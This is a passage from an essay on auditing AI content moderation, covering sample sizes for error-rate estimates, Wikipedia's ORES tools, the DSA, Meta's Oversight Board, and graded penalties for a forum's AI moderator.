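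The size of the sample depends on how precise the answer has to be. Suppose the platform expects that moderators would reverse about 10 per cent of removals (p = 0.10) and wants to estimate the rate to within 2 percentage points (E = 0.02). For the usual 95 per cent confidence, the number of cases is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E² = 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004 ≈ 865

If three moderators spend ten minutes each on every case, the audit takes about 433 hours. A large platform can easily do that every few months. The nutrition board can't, but it probably makes so few findings of bad faith that it could review them all. If it makes too many for that, a sample of 100 would give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

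An invented audit of 865 removals might look like this:

| Three moderators' votes | Removals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All would remove | 600 | 69.4% |
| Two would remove, one would keep | 150 | 17.3% |
| One would remove, two would keep | 80 | 9.2% |
| All would keep | 35 | 4.0% |

A company could use these results to report an error rate of 4 per cent by counting only the unanimous reversals, while a critic could report 31 per cent by counting every removal to which anyone objected. Most moderators would reverse 115 removals, or 13.3 per cent, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points. If the board had set a limit of one in ten, this rate would clearly exceed it, and the AI moderator would lose its power to remove posts for bad faith. The 35 unanimous reversals are the best place to look for plain mistakes, and the 230 split cases are more useful for discussing what the rule should mean.

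The DSA requires much less. Under Article 15, all but small companies must report at least once a year on their use of automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. A company could publish one average without reporting how often its reviewers disagreed.

Comparing groups takes more cases than estimating the overall rate. If one member in ten writes in a second language and removals follow the same proportions, a random sample of 865 removals will include only about 87 of their posts, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points for that group. The platform should therefore draw extra cases from small groups and reduce their weight when it calculates the overall rate.

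York and McSherry want audits to pay particular attention to vulnerable communities, conflict zones, and languages for which developers have little training data. They cite leaked documents showing that Meta's systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77 per cent of the time. CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that campaigns against online antisemitism, is more concerned about what platforms leave up. It cites coded hateful messages, such as a juice box emoji used to mean Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews", and inconsistent enforcement against accounts with large followings. An audit that sampled only removals could investigate York and McSherry's complaint, but not CyberWell's.

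Bias by viewpoint is harder to check for than bias by language. If the AI moderator removes more posts by people who doubt the standard advice on salt, it may be biased against them, or more of them may badger others. Human moderators can help distinguish these explanations by voting on the same cases without seeing the AI's verdicts, unless they share its bias. In case they do, the board could invite a few members who doubt the advice to judge the cases too, and publish their votes separately.

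### Who runs the audit?

Engineers usually choose a model's training data, build and audit the model, and decide what to do with its scores. Halfaker and Geiger designed ORES to separate these jobs so that Wikipedia's volunteers could take on some of them. They made its code and training data public and didn't try to build a single classifier to enforce one standard of quality.

Levonian and colleagues built ORES-Inspect because most feedback they saw on systems like ORES came from an editor who had noticed a single bad prediction. The tool helps editors find out whether that prediction is part of a pattern. They can filter 35.6 million edits from 2019, for instance to those by newcomers or those on pages about LGBT history, then label the ones where ORES and other editors disagreed and take the results to the developers. Checking disagreements finds mistakes faster than random sampling,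 but it can't produce an overall error rate, and it misses mistakes that ORES and the editors both made.

Wikibench, which Kuo, Halfaker and colleagues described in 2024, lets Wikipedia editors assemble the data for evaluating an AI system. Editors label edits individually, discuss the ones they disagree about, and record their disagreements along with any consensus. This suits judgments about bad faith better than a dataset with one correct answer for each case, because the board also needs to know how editors disagreed.

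Neither tool can force anyone to fix a model. Levonian and colleagues say that convincing a system's designers to act is a separate obstacle, though they describe Wikipedia's developers as keen to hear from the community. Members of a commercial platform are worse off, since they usually can't see the decisions they would need to audit.

The Oversight Board may be the closest thing Meta has to an outside auditor. When Meta announced its move to AI in March 2026, the Board called for independent oversight of the transition and enough data to assess performance. On 1 October it invited public comments for a report meant to guide the whole industry. It asked how language models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when the models should pass cases to people, and how to prevent bias and invented output. It also asked for research on moderating images, audio, video and languages with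 little training data, and for ways to make enforcement and appeals clearer to users and to test and audit the systems. By then the Board had early access to Meta's new system, so it could ask Meta questions that outsiders wouldn't know to ask. But that access was confidential, so outsiders will have trouble checking the Board's conclusions. Meta also doesn't have to follow the Board's general recommendations.

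EFF's July recommendations put more of the duty on companies. EFF says they should audit their own systems and their suppliers', publish regular assessments of how their moderation affects human rights, and have people decide appeals promptly, with a chance for users to add context. EFF also asked lawmakers not to effectively require automated moderation or dictate design choices that favour or disfavour particular expression. A law requiring platforms to publish the results of a blind audit would respect both limits, because it wouldn't dictate what they remove or which tools they use.

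### Matching the penalty to the doubt

The nutrition board doesn't have to choose between ignoring the man and banning him. It could require stronger evidence and more human involvement as the penalty becomes more severe:

| Measure | Evidence needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A label reading "Answered above", with a link | An answer in the thread | AI moderator alone, with random checks |
| One reply a day in this thread, for two days | Repeated requests after an answer or a wish to stop | AI moderator, with a volunteer's approval to extend it |
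| Removal of a reply | A breach of a published rule on conduct, with the relevant posts quoted | AI moderator if the breach is clear, otherwise a volunteer |
| A ban for bad faith | A pattern across several threads, and the member's response to it | Three volunteers, who vote before seeing the AI moderator's view |

The wording of the label matters because calling his reply "Possible sealioning" would accuse the man in front of the whole board, which could hurt him more than quietly removing the reply. "Answered above" describes the thread, and anyone can check whether it is true.

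The formula for deciding when to remove a post also works for deciding when to slow down or ban a member. If the board thinks slowing down a sincere member is half as bad as failing to slow down a sealioner, the threshold for slowing someone down is 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or about 33 per cent, compared with the board's 75 per cent for removal. If a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad as a missed one, the threshold for a ban is 95 per cent. The invented 21 per cent chance that the man is a sealioner, based on the thread alone, is too low for any of these measures. The 68 per cent chance based on his other threads would justify slowing him down, but not removing his reply for bad faith or banning him.

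A real board won't know these probabilities, but it can still tell weak evidence from strong. A limit that expires after two days does little harm if the board has misjudged him. The sincere patient can still ask for a free version of the trial, and the woman has peace for most of the two days.

Milder measures can also be less visible. Article 17 of the DSA covers demotion and removal, but it may not cover labels, and it is debatable whether slowing someone's posts counts as a partial suspension of the service. A platform might therefore prefer to slow people down without telling them. The nutrition board should give members reasons for these measures too, because a member who doesn't know that software is holding back his replies can't question the decision.
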